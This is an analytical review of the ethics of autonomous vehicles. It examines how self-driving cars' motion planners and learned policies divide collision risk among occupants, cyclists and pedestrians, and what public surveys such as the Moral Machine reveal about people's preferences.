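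The first buyers of AVs will probably be richer than average, so cars that favour their occupants would also shift danger from richer people to poorer ones. Berkey concedes that it is normally good for a firm to make its products safer for its customers, but doing so does not make most products more dangerous to others. Large SUVs are an exception, and he finds their sale troubling too. If everyone could afford an AV, he would allow the cars to favour their occupants somewhat over people who still chose to drive themselves.

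He concludes that no firm may be the first to sell an AV that systematically favours its occupants. Once one firm has, others probably may too, because a firm that refused would lose its buyers to the competitor and protect nobody. This second conclusion depends on how buyers behave, since if even a tenth of a firm's customers would stay with it, its refusal would keep some of the more dangerous cars off the road.

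### Should a car step into somebody else's crash?

An AV may also be able to prevent a crash between other people by getting in the way. In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and the car could save the crowd by ramming him. Keeling thinks requiring the car to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding. But a planner that minimised total risk would ram him even if the outcome were quite uncertain. If each of five pedestrians faced a risk of only 0.3, their total risk of 1.5 would exceed the motorcyclist's maximum possible risk of 1.

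Keeling relies on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which may not apply to an AV. In an earlier paper, *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a trolley has a default course, the track it is already on, whereas an AV has none because its software calculates every trajectory, including the one straight ahead.

This is true of how the car chooses, but the distinction between causing and allowing harm depends on how the harm comes about. The motorcyclist would skid into the crowd even if the AV were not there, so a car that brakes allows those deaths without causing them. When an AV passes a cyclist, any danger to her comes from the AV, whichever path it takes. The distinction therefore matters much less for the ordinary division of risk around the AV's own path than for crashes between other people.

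McMahan's view of the careful driver supports a middle position. The motorcyclist chose an activity that can endanger others, so it may be permissible to stop him by force, but it would not follow that a passing car has a duty to do so.

In their 2025 book on self-driving cars, Paulo and Kirchmair consider a harder case, in which an empty AV with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians and can be stopped only by steering a small AV with one passenger into its path. They think this is wrong because it uses the passenger as a barrier, although they would allow a car to turn away from a larger group towards a smaller one. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, replies that philosophers have never agreed on an explanation for this difference. Thomson herself later gave up the view that a passer-by may turn the trolley. Hölzer also criticises the book for setting probabilities aside and, like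 Davnall, thinks a car should brake by default.

In a training exercise from Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, an AV with no passenger is waiting at a red light. A human driver enters the junction on green, and a pedestrian starts to cross right in front of that driver's car. The AV calculates that the car will hit the pedestrian. It can stay where it is or move forward and block the car's way. Participants choose an option and justify their choice. The exercise, which Prégent and Grinbaum adapted from work by Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, does not include an answer.

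Blocking the car is easier to defend than ramming the motorcyclist. Nobody inside the AV can be hurt, and the car's driver, protected by a seat belt and a steel body, would probably suffer much less than the pedestrian. The driver has done nothing wrong but is about to injure someone, and on McMahan's view it is fair for such a person to bear some of the harm.

The case for blocking the driver's way depends on the AV's prediction being right. Suppose blocking would certainly cause a crash with a harm of 0.2 to the driver, and the pedestrian would suffer a harm of 0.7 if hit. Blocking then reduces total risk only if the driver would otherwise have more than about a 29 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian. Drivers often brake at the last moment and pedestrians often jump back, so an AV that intervened in every apparent emergency could cause more injuries than it prevented. The AV would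 also have to enter the junction against a red light, where other drivers would not expect it. It can sound its horn without waiting to be sure, because a false alarm would do very little harm.

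## How is fairness built into driving software, and how well does it work?

Any motion planner distributes risk among road users, whether or not its designers meant it to. A planner that scores trajectories only on travel time and comfort still takes the car closer to some people than to others. To control this, engineers can write ethical principles into the scoring or train a neural network to follow them.

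Some early designs applied ethical rules only in emergencies. The planner in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) chooses at each step among 15 combinations of acceleration and steering, normally based on progress, traffic rules and distance from other road users. If all 15 would cause a collision, it switches to one of three moral rules: one minimises total expected harm, another also penalises an uneven spread of harm, and the third protects the worst-off. In the street scene with the cyclist, none of these rules would run, because the car can always stay behind her, so how closely it passed would depend on the planner's ordinary settings.

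### How the Geisslinger planner picks a trajectory

Geisslinger and colleagues instead apply their principles to every plan the car makes. Their planner generates many trajectories that differ in speed and in position across the road, then estimates the risk each one poses to every road user it has detected. A neural network predicts a cloud of possible positions for each road user, and the collision probability depends on how much of that cloud would overlap with the car.

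The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. Valid ones avoid a predicted collision and stay below the maximum acceptable risk. If there are any valid trajectories, the planner ignores the rest and adds up three costs for each:

J_total = J_Risk + J_Comfort + J_Mobility.

J_Risk is the weighted sum of the principles from the previous section, and J_Mobility rises as the trip gets slower. The planner picks the trajectory with the lowest total. Because the terms are added together, a faster trip can outweigh a small increase in a cyclist's risk, as long as the trajectory stays below the ceiling.

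The planner applies the ceiling differently to the AV than to everyone else. If the AV might collide with any of three cars, with a risk of 0.01 from each, the planner combines these into a total risk of 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03. It does not do this for the cyclist because it lacks the information to estimate the risk other cars pose to her. Her total risk could therefore exceed the ceiling without the planner detecting it.

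### What the harm score measures

The harm estimate starts from the change in velocity that each party would suffer. For party A in a collision with party B, this is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one relative to the other. The fraction in front gives the lighter party the larger share of the change.

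Δv then goes into the S-shaped harm formula given earlier, which Geisslinger and colleagues fitted to American crash records, separately for people in vehicles and people without a protective shell. The formula gives the probability that the collision will injure somebody seriously or worse, meaning level 3 or above on a six-level medical scale. A crash certain to break a person's thigh bone and one certain to kill them can therefore both score 1. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to rank death against lifelong disability. Because the score barely differs between a speed that would probably kill someone and one that would seriously injure them, it does little to make the planner slow from the first to the second.

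Li and Okhrin reuse this model and list its constants as c₀ = 4.457 and c₁ = 0.177, with small corrections for side and rear impacts. Suppose a 2,000-kilogram AV and a 1,000-kilogram car collide head-on, each travelling at 50 km/h. With speeds converted to metres per second, the model gives a harm of about 0.24 for people in the lighter car and 0.06 for people in the AV.

The same constants give an 80-kilogram pedestrian a harm of only 0.11 when the AV hits them at 50 km/h. That looks far too low for someone without a seat belt or a car body to protect them. Li and Okhrin list no separate constants for pedestrians and cyclists, so if they used these constants for everyone, their software underestimates the harm to the most vulnerable road users.

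### The test in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the AV's risk, and a standard one, which did not consider risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated scenarios in towns, on country roads and on motorways. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous.

Most of the risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner kept the AV's own risk close to the selfish planner's and put much less risk on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in the AV, since a collision would hurt them more.

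The simulated accidents gave weaker support, because the total harm to people outside the AV was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the main benefit then appears only in the planner's own risk estimates, which it was designed to minimise. If those estimates are wrong, the planner can lower them without protecting anyone.

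The test also doesn't show which principle helped. Geisslinger and colleagues weighted all of them equally, and the cyclist example showed that one term can still determine the choice under equal weights. A comparison with a planner that minimised only total risk would have been more informative. If that planner had protected pedestrians just as well, the terms for equality and worst harm would have added nothing in these scenarios.

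### Risk as the other driver sees it

Tolksdorf and colleagues objected that planners measure risk only from the AV's point of view, so they calculate two risks for each pairing of the AV with another road user. The first is the AV's risk of colliding with that road user, given what the AV knows. The second is the road user's risk of colliding with the AV, given what they can probably tell about its next move. The AV has to estimate this second risk as well, based on how predictable its plan would be to an outside observer.

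The planner can minimise any of three costs:

- The egoistic cost, J_e, averages the AV's risk from each of the others over the next two seconds.
- The altruistic cost, J_a, averages their risks from the AV.
- The collective cost is J_c = (J_e + J_a)/2.

The collective cost includes everyone but is still a kind of total. It has no term for equality, so it doesn't prevent one person from bearing most of the risk.

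Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 from recorded motorway traffic. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two costs, at low, moderate and high uncertainty about the AV's next move. In one scenario, the AV had to turn left across traffic. It turned before the other car arrived when it used the egoistic cost, but waited when it used the collective cost.

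Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the AV's risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered that of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. These percentages have different bases, so they do not show by themselves how much total risk fell. If the AV and one other road user each had a cost of 100 under the egoistic planner, the AV's would rise to about 108 and the other's would fall to between 78 and 92, taking the total from 200 to between 186 and 200. This fits the finding that the collective planner matched or beat the egoistic one on overall risk. Much of the benefit may come from moving risk onto the AV.

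Pure altruism led to the highest overall risk. It greatly increased the danger to the AV but did not consistently make others much safer than the collective planner did. At the T-junctions, when others found the AV hard to predict, the altruistic AV travelled 46 metres on average, against 52 for the egoistic one. It was also closer to the nearest vehicle, with 3.6 metres between centres instead of 4.1. This is probably because an AV that hesitates in a junction stays in the way of traffic, and the simulated traffic would not steer round it.

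The planner probably made this worse by assuming, when it estimates other people's risk, that they will be exactly where the AV predicts. The AV's uncertainty about their movements enters only the egoistic cost, which the altruistic planner ignores. In the merging scenarios, when others could predict the AV well, the altruistic AV came within 7.8 metres of the nearest vehicle on average, while the egoistic AV kept 9.3 metres away. But a driver who does something unexpected endangers both cars. The result is therefore evidence against leaving the AV out of the calculation in this way, and weaker evidence on whether a car should accept extra risk for others.

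Other drivers' uncertainty also changed how the collective planner behaved. At one merge, the AV accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not. This is sensible for traffic flow, but it gives the least room to the drivers watching the AV most carefully.

The simulation tested only part of the original idea. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty levels by hand, because software that estimates how well others can predict an AV is still at an early stage. Everyone in a scenario had the same level, so no scenario contained both a driver with a clear view of the AV and one with the AV in a blind spot. The researchers also simplified how severity differs between the two parties, and they expect a better model to show a larger difference between the two risks. The results are therefore more informative about who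 can predict whom than about who would be injured worse.

### Training a car under a risk limit

Li and Okhrin use ethical costs in training, so the car does not need to calculate them on the road. Their paper, which they later renamed *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, presents EthicAR, a system that learns by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. EthicAR chooses a speed and a position on the road based on the positions and speeds of up to eight vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists. Conventional controllers then steer and brake.

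The software gains points for speed and progress, and 25 more for reaching its destination. It loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same penalty as for leaving the road.

A separate ethical cost has to correct for this. It combines average risk, inequality and worst harm from Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, with equal weights, and omits responsibility. If J is the expected reward and D the expected total ethical cost, training looks for the policy that makes J as high as possible while keeping D at or below a limit η. It does so by maximising

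J − λ(D − η),

where λ is a penalty that rises while the policy exceeds the limit. Because the limit applies to an average over many drives, it is weaker protection than a ceiling on each person's risk. A policy could meet it by driving very safely almost all the time and very dangerously now and then.

Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the training replays them more often than ordinary driving. Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR on 1,300 scenes that Waymo recorded in six American cities and tested it on 75 others. They compared an ethical version with a selfish version, whose cost covered only the AV's risk, and with a standard system that had neither cost. The table gives the average risks and their spread.

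| Version | Cost limit | Risk to the AV | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.082 ± 0.054 | 0.398 ± 0.177 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 ± 0.014 | 0.099 ± 0.070 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.071 ± 0.074 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 ± 0.011 | 0.119 ± 0.116 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 ± 0.012 | 0.099 ± 0.076 |

With the stricter limit, the ethical version reduced the risk to others by about 82 per cent compared with the standard system, and the selfish version reduced it by 75 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from avoiding collisions, which usually endanger both parties. The difference between the two versions is smaller than the spread of results within either one.

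Li and Okhrin also conclude that protecting others makes the AV itself safer. That holds at the stricter limit, but at a limit of 1.0 the selfish version put the AV at lower risk. The two versions' costs measure different things, so the same limit may be harder to meet in one than in the other.

A fair objective can still produce a less fair car if the software learns it badly. In a simpler version of the system, without a memory of earlier moments, training with the ethical cost led to more risk for others than training with the selfish cost at all three limits tested. At the strictest limit, the risk was 0.213 with the ethical cost and 0.158 with the selfish cost.

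A more basic problem is how EthicAR estimates collision probability. The software sets the probability to zero unless the AV and the other road user would overlap if both followed their predicted paths. If an AV planned to pass 20 centimetres from a cyclist, the software would calculate no risk to her at that moment, even though she might wobble. The training cost and the test results both depend on this estimate, so neither would show whether the AV regularly passed too close.

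EthicAR behaved better than that in the one cyclist scene Li and Okhrin describe in detail. On a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic, the standard system tried to squeeze past a cyclist, while EthicAR stayed behind. In another scene, where two of the other systems crashed, EthicAR had priority but gave way to a car turning into its path.

### Learning ethics from two people

Li and Okhrin chose the principles themselves, but software can also infer what people value from their judgments of examples. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried this with a small neural network that would take over from an AV's usual software when braking could no longer prevent a collision. The network's only options are to keep going, swerve left or swerve right, so it cannot select braking in a straight line, which would reduce the force of the impact.

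The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians stand in each direction. Two college students, or people from a similar population, compared pairs of choices and picked the more ethical one. A second network turned their answers into scores. If choices A and B score r_A and r_B, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

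1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A's score is higher by 1, there is a 73 per cent chance that A is preferred. These learned scores made up 70 per cent of the reward in training, and basic safety rules made up the other 30 per cent.

Mbrice and colleagues then found that the network chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians in 17 of the 40 test scenarios, or 42.5 per cent. When they removed the human judgements and trained it directly on a reward they had designed, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The two results may not be directly comparable, because a single run on the 40 test scenarios could score 90 or 92.5 per cent but not 90.3.

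Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the network learned these preferences accurately. But the network never swerved left, although that was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios, so always swerving left would have scored 50 per cent. A preference for self-sacrifice would not explain why the network avoided only the left. The researchers also describe their scoring network as overfitting to noise in the raters' answers, which is a simpler explanation of the poor result.

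A second experiment used a rule that the researchers call Kantian, under which the correct action is always to keep going. The network learned this rule easily, but it could do so without using any information about the scenario. Mbrice and colleagues treat the experiment only as a check that the training worked.

Even with thousands of raters, this design would still rely on the assumptions of a trolley case. The network receives the number of pedestrians in each direction as a known fact and makes one choice, with no chance to replan. The study includes a picture from a driving simulator only as an illustration, and the network never drove a simulated car.

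### Scoring a trajectory by people's reasons

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score a planner's choice after the fact by how well it matches what the people it affects would want. Its example comes from a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist where double solid lines forbade overtaking, until the human driver took over and passed.

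In their simulated version, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on an empty road. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants space and dislikes having a car behind her for long. Each gets a score Fᵢ between 0 and 1 for how well a trajectory serves their reason, and the overall score is

S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃).

The weights w add up to 1. The balance factor B is highest when the weights are equal and falls to zero if any weight is zero.

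With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap ranked best of the four trajectories. Staying behind ranked last, even though it was the only option that obeyed the rule against overtaking. Suryana and colleagues present this result as a way to reveal the conflict, not as a recommendation to break the law. They also found that small changes in the weights could suddenly change which trajectory ranked best.

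The close pass may result partly from averaging each person's score over the whole trajectory, which gives a brief danger little weight. If the cyclist's score falls from 1 to 0.2 for one second of a ten-second manoeuvre, her average falls only to 0.92. Following her for a long time, by contrast, lowers both her score and the driver's at every moment. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner avoids this problem because it uses the most dangerous moment of the trajectory rather than an average.

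The balance factor does not protect the cyclist either. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four trajectories' scores by the same number. It can show that a set of weights neglects somebody, but it cannot change which trajectory scores best unless it is zero.

A regulator could still use a score like this to assess the priorities implied by a car's behaviour, without access to its code. This would work best with separate scores for each person and for the worst moment, because a single total hides the close pass.

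### Traffic that does not react

None of these studies reports a test in a real car. They differ in how they handle other road users' reactions and in who decided how much each consideration should count.

| Study | Did others react to the AV? | Who set the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Geisslinger and colleagues | No | The researchers, equally |
| Tolksdorf and colleagues | No | The researchers, equally for the AV's and others' risk |
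| Li and Okhrin | Not stated | The researchers, equally |
| Mbrice and colleagues | No moving traffic | The researchers, with two raters supplying the preferences |
| Suryana and colleagues | Not modelled in the score | The researchers, equally at first and then varied |

Equal weights are a reasonable starting point for an experiment, but they are no more neutral than other weights. In each case the researchers also chose how to scale the terms.

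Simulating other drivers without reactions could distort the results in either direction. Suppose an AV merges at 40 km/h, 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If neither changes speed, they collide after 3.6 seconds. A real driver could respond after a second, brake gently at 1 m/s², and match the AV's speed with more than 3 metres to spare. A simulation without reactions would record this merge as a crash, which exaggerates the danger of assertive driving and makes a planner that waits look better than it should.

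Such a test also leaves out other dangers. A cyclist may swerve when a car passes close by, but a simulated cyclist on a fixed path rides straight. Drivers may also lose patience behind a cautious AV and overtake it into oncoming traffic. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner would not account for that danger even if the simulated drivers did react, because it leaves out collisions between other road users, including those the AV causes.

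Geisslinger and colleagues left their responsibility principle, the most disputed part of the planner, out of the test because the simulated road users did not interact with the AV. Road users on fixed paths cannot use the room they have to avoid a collision. They also cannot learn not to step in front of AVs on purpose, which the principle is also meant to discourage.

Simulated drivers who brake and swerve would make a better test, but someone would have to decide how readily they do so. If they always made room, a planner could score well by relying on them to get out of the way. A trial with a real car on a closed course could check for this without waiting for collisions, by measuring how much space the car leaves a cyclist and how often it forces other drivers to brake.

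## What do people want the car to do?

Geisslinger and colleagues left it to society to set the weights in their planner. Surveys might show what people could agree on, but people's answers depend a lot on which options they are given.

### Forty million forced choices

The best-known survey began in 2016 as a website called the Moral Machine. Each screen showed an AV that would kill somebody whether it stayed on course or swerved. In one example, the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. They judged 13 accidents in a session and could do more than one session.

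*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The accidents varied in nine ways: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, men or women, fit or unfit, high or low social status, lawful or unlawful crossing, passengers or pedestrians, and swerving or staying on course. The researchers used a statistical method called conjoint analysis to estimate how much each factor contributed to people's choices while the others also varied. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing old ones. Since there were only two options, people spared the younger side about three times in four.

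People most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for saving women, fit people and people of high status. Almost half a million users also gave their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these divided them into groups with opposite preferences.

Preferences differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin American, had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and fit people. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

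These people chose to visit a website about car crashes, so they were not a representative sample of any country. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why and should expect a backlash when an AV kills a child, but they did not propose that governments simply adopt the results.

### When people may decline to choose

People who choose to save a woman over a man may have a strong preference or only a slight one. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose which kind of person an AV should save, and 87.7 per cent chose women over men. The other group could also say that the car should treat both equally, and 97.9 per cent did.

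Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's options. The first two options included whom the car would kill, while the third included only that it would treat lives equally. Awad and colleagues argued that the third could just as accurately have been worded as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. That wording lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender.

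The reply also included new data from a page that Moral Machine users could open after their 13 decisions. The page had a slider for each factor, and the midpoint meant that the factor should not count. The table compares the three methods.

| Preference | Forced choice | Equal treatment allowed | Sliders (585,531 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Strong | The only question on which equal treatment was not the most common answer | Strong |
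| Young over old | Strong | About 80% for equal treatment | Strong |
| Lawful over unlawful | Fairly strong | Equal treatment most common, but 53.1% for the lawful under the second wording | Strong |
| Women over men | Weak | 97.9% for equal treatment | Equal treatment most common |
| High status over low | Clear | 84.7% for ignoring status under the second wording | Equal treatment most common |

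Most people want the car to save more lives, whichever method is used to ask them, and there is little support for letting it consider gender or status when the method lets people reject this. It is less clear whether they want it to consider age, and neither method is neutral on that question. One offers the attractive word "equally", and the other uses sliders whose starting positions the software set from the choices the user had just made. Over 99 per cent of users moved at least one slider, but some may have left the age slider near its starting position.

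Equal treatment also doesn't fully determine what a car should do. If it must hit either a man or a woman, it still needs a way to choose after ignoring gender. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore separate impartiality, which only rules out certain reasons, from the decision rule it needs. The car could choose at random, alternate between staying and swerving, or always stay on course. They offered participants each of these as the third option in dilemmas about age, status and gender. Most participants wanted impartiality, and the decision rule they liked best was staying on course. Davnall's car, which brakes in a straight line whoever is in front of it, is close to what they wanted.

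The rule has a troubling exception. Suppose a car will kill a child and her mother if it stays on course, but can spare one of them by swerving left or the other by swerving right. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules here, so that the car swerves to avoid the unnecessary death and picks the side at random.

### A car between two others

All these dilemmas end in certain death. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) instead presents a survey, carried out with Matthias Uhl, on how AVs should position themselves on the road, a choice every AV makes constantly. In December 2021, 1,807 people in Germany each saw one picture of an AV driving between two other road users. They could drag the AV left or right in 99 small steps. The sample matched the population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and federal state.

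The instructions said that a collision was very unlikely, that coming closer to a vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. The total probability of a collision was lowest in the exact middle and rose exponentially towards either side.

When each of the other cars held one person, participants put the AV almost exactly in the middle. When one car held more people than the other, they moved the AV, on average, towards the car with fewer people. This makes a collision more likely but reduces the number of people it would probably kill. Some invented figures illustrate this trade-off for five people in the left-hand car and one in the right-hand car.

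| Per million encounters | AV in the middle | AV nearer the car with one person |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the car carrying five | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Collisions with the car carrying one | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| All collisions | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Expected deaths if the AV is empty | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Expected deaths if the AV has one passenger | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Answers of this kind could in principle supply the weights that planners need. Suppose moving the AV multiplies the risk of hitting the right-hand car by r and divides the risk of hitting the left-hand car by r. If the AV is empty and somebody thinks the left-hand car matters N times as much as the right-hand one, the best position minimises N/r + r, which gives r = √N. Someone who chooses r = 2 is therefore treating the five people in the left-hand car as four times as important as the one person in the right-hand car, while someone who stays in the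 middle, at r = 1, is treating the two cars alike.

In some versions, participants imagined sitting in the AV. The middle was then the safest position for them, but where they put the car did not differ significantly from where other people put an empty one. This was unexpected, because earlier surveys in which deaths were certain had found a gap between the car people praise and the car they would buy. To check whether participants had misunderstood the picture, Krügel and Uhl invited 108 of them back and asked where a collision was least likely, and 99 correctly answered the middle.

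The generosity may still involve little sacrifice. In the example, moving over raises the passenger's risk from 2.0 to 2.5 in a million, and the passenger is imaginary. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with money that participants lose whenever "their" car has a collision. The lone driver on the right is the worst affected, because their risk doubles. A planner designed to spread risk evenly would count this against the move, but no participant had to imagine being that driver.

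### Do countries agree about ordinary risk?

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries with different cultures. In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of an accident against its severity rather than simply minimising the probability. The balance they struck hardly differed between countries. The conflict between which cars people praise and which they want to ride in also disappeared in every country. Krügel and Uhl conclude that a global consensus is easier to reach on how to divide risk than on whom to hit in a crash.

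Much of the contrast between this result and the Moral Machine's three clusters may come from the questions. The clusters differed most over age, gender, status and pets. The German task described road users only by numbers and a type of vehicle, which left cultures little to disagree about. The Moral Machine also found that people wanted to save more lives, and countries differed mainly in how strongly they wanted this. Similar national averages can also hide sharp disagreement within each country. The German task's result is still encouraging for anyone who wants one planner to work in many places, because a planner seldom has data on anyone's age or status.

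Most participants in eight countries seem not to share Berkey and Kauppinen's view that people who travel by car should bear more of the risk, or at least did not act on it when they divided up risk. The German participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.088). In the larger study, no country's participants gave cyclists any bonus beyond what their greater vulnerability justified.

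### How much danger will people accept for themselves?

The German survey used only tiny risks. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) varied the stated risk of serious injury, including death, from 10 to 90 per cent in four experiments with Americans recruited online. Participants programmed an AV to act for them in a tunnel where five pedestrians suddenly crossed. The AV could drive on towards the pedestrians or swerve into the wall and endanger the driver, who was usually the participant.

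In the first experiment, with 94 people, the driver and the pedestrians always faced the same risk. As it rose from 10 to 90 per cent, participants became less willing to swerve. The effect was small, but a planner that multiplies probability by a fixed weight could not reproduce it. Such a planner would make the same choice at every level of risk, swerving if the driver counts for less than five pedestrians and not swerving if the driver counts for more. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) proposes that the penalty for a risk should grow faster than its probability, which would suit people who find a likely death more than proportionally bad. But that would not explain this result if the same curve applied to everyone, because five equal penalties always add up to more than one. Participants apparently became more protective of themselves as their own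 danger grew.

The second experiment, with 276 people, varied the two risks separately, setting each at 10, 50 or 90 per cent. People swerved more often when the pedestrians were in greater danger and less often when the driver was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of the driver's risk was 0.33 and that of the pedestrians' risk was 0.28. When the driver's risk was low, most people swerved.

In the third, 111 people said how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before the car should swerve. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it. This is a sign that people will put themselves in danger for others, as de Melo and colleagues say, but a weaker one than it looks. With five pedestrians, minimising total risk means swerving as soon as each pedestrian's risk exceeds a fifth of the driver's, so if the driver's risk is 50 per cent, the threshold should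 be 10 per cent. Somebody who set it at 40 per cent, still below the driver's risk, would be counting their own safety four times as heavily as a stranger's.

The average threshold may also not reflect anyone's choice. De Melo and colleagues scored people who always swerved as 0 and people who never swerved as 100. If 55 per cent of people always swerved and 45 per cent never did, the average would be 45, even though nobody had chosen a threshold.

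The last experiment kept the driver's risk at 90 per cent and told 200 people what others had supposedly done. When the pedestrians' risk was also 90 per cent, some participants read that 85 per cent of people in earlier studies had swerved into the wall, and others read that 35 per cent had. Those who believed that most people swerved were more likely to swerve. Many of the others swerved too, so people were not simply copying. But survey answers partly reflect what respondents think everyone else would do, so publishing a majority view could help to produce a majority in later surveys.

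These findings are consistent with the German ones if people will accept small risks to themselves for the sake of others but become less willing as the risk grows. Since nearly all driving involves small risks, that would be good news for ordinary planning. But the comparison is loose because the tasks differed in many ways besides the size of the risk.

### Eighteen experts behind a cyclist

Survey clicks don't record people's reasons. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 AV experts (12 academics and six from industry) about theirs. The experts watched a video in which an AV comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking and no passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty. The passenger has an important meeting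 and will arrive on time only if the car keeps its speed.

The reasons the experts gave in answer to the broader questions about planning fell into 13 categories, from moral principles to the details of braking and steering. In the cyclist case, they consistently put safety first. They were more flexible about the law and thought the right decision depended on the circumstances. They treated efficiency, comfort and public acceptance as considerations to trade off against one another. Suryana and colleagues used these findings to build a framework that lets the car depart from a traffic rule, within limits, when strict obedience would defeat something more important and the departure is well justified.

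The framework is more useful to a designer than a percentage because the designer can check a reason against a new case. If the experts would cross the line because the opposite lane is empty, the car should not cross when a bend hides that lane. But the study used only 18 people, recruited through the researchers' own networks and by referral, so it cannot show how common a view is even among experts. The description they read may also have biased their answers. It explains why the passenger is in a hurry but gives only the cyclist's speed. Each minute behind her delays the passenger by half a minute. A reader who learned that she was 12 years old, or that a car had clipped her the week before, might find the delay easier to accept.

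### Who was asked?

Cyclists may not want the flexibility that the experts allowed. In Salzburg Research's *What cyclists expect from self-driving vehicles*, members of a focus group wanted AVs to recognise other road users without fail and reliably follow traffic rules. They also wanted to know whether a vehicle was driving itself and what it was about to do. A focus group is small, but its answers suggest something the positioning task could not show, that cyclists may care as much about being able to predict what a car will do as about how wide a gap it leaves.

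The larger studies mostly reflect the perspective of people inside the car. In the German survey, 93 per cent of participants had a driving licence and 78 per cent drove regularly. Its age limits excluded children and people over 69, who include many of the slowest and most fragile pedestrians. De Melo and colleagues put none of their participants in the pedestrians' place, and suggest that people might answer differently from that position.

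Goodall applies Sven Ove Hansson's questions about risk. Hansson asks whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, help to decide on it and have the relevant information, and whether some of them cannot be informed or included at all. A child at the kerb fares badly on nearly all of these questions. Hansson also asks whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure. A car company does, and a survey respondent who drives to work also does, to a small extent.

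### Does a majority bind the designer?

Krügel argues for asking the public because citizens use the roads and should have a say in which risks are acceptable there. If they have no say, engineers whose employer sells the cars decide how to weigh those risks. Asking beforehand also helps because drivers in a hurry don't keep the distances they would recommend in a calm moment, but an AV can be made to keep them. Awad and colleagues add the practical point that if citizens reject the rules, they will refuse the cars, and any safety the cars offer will be lost.

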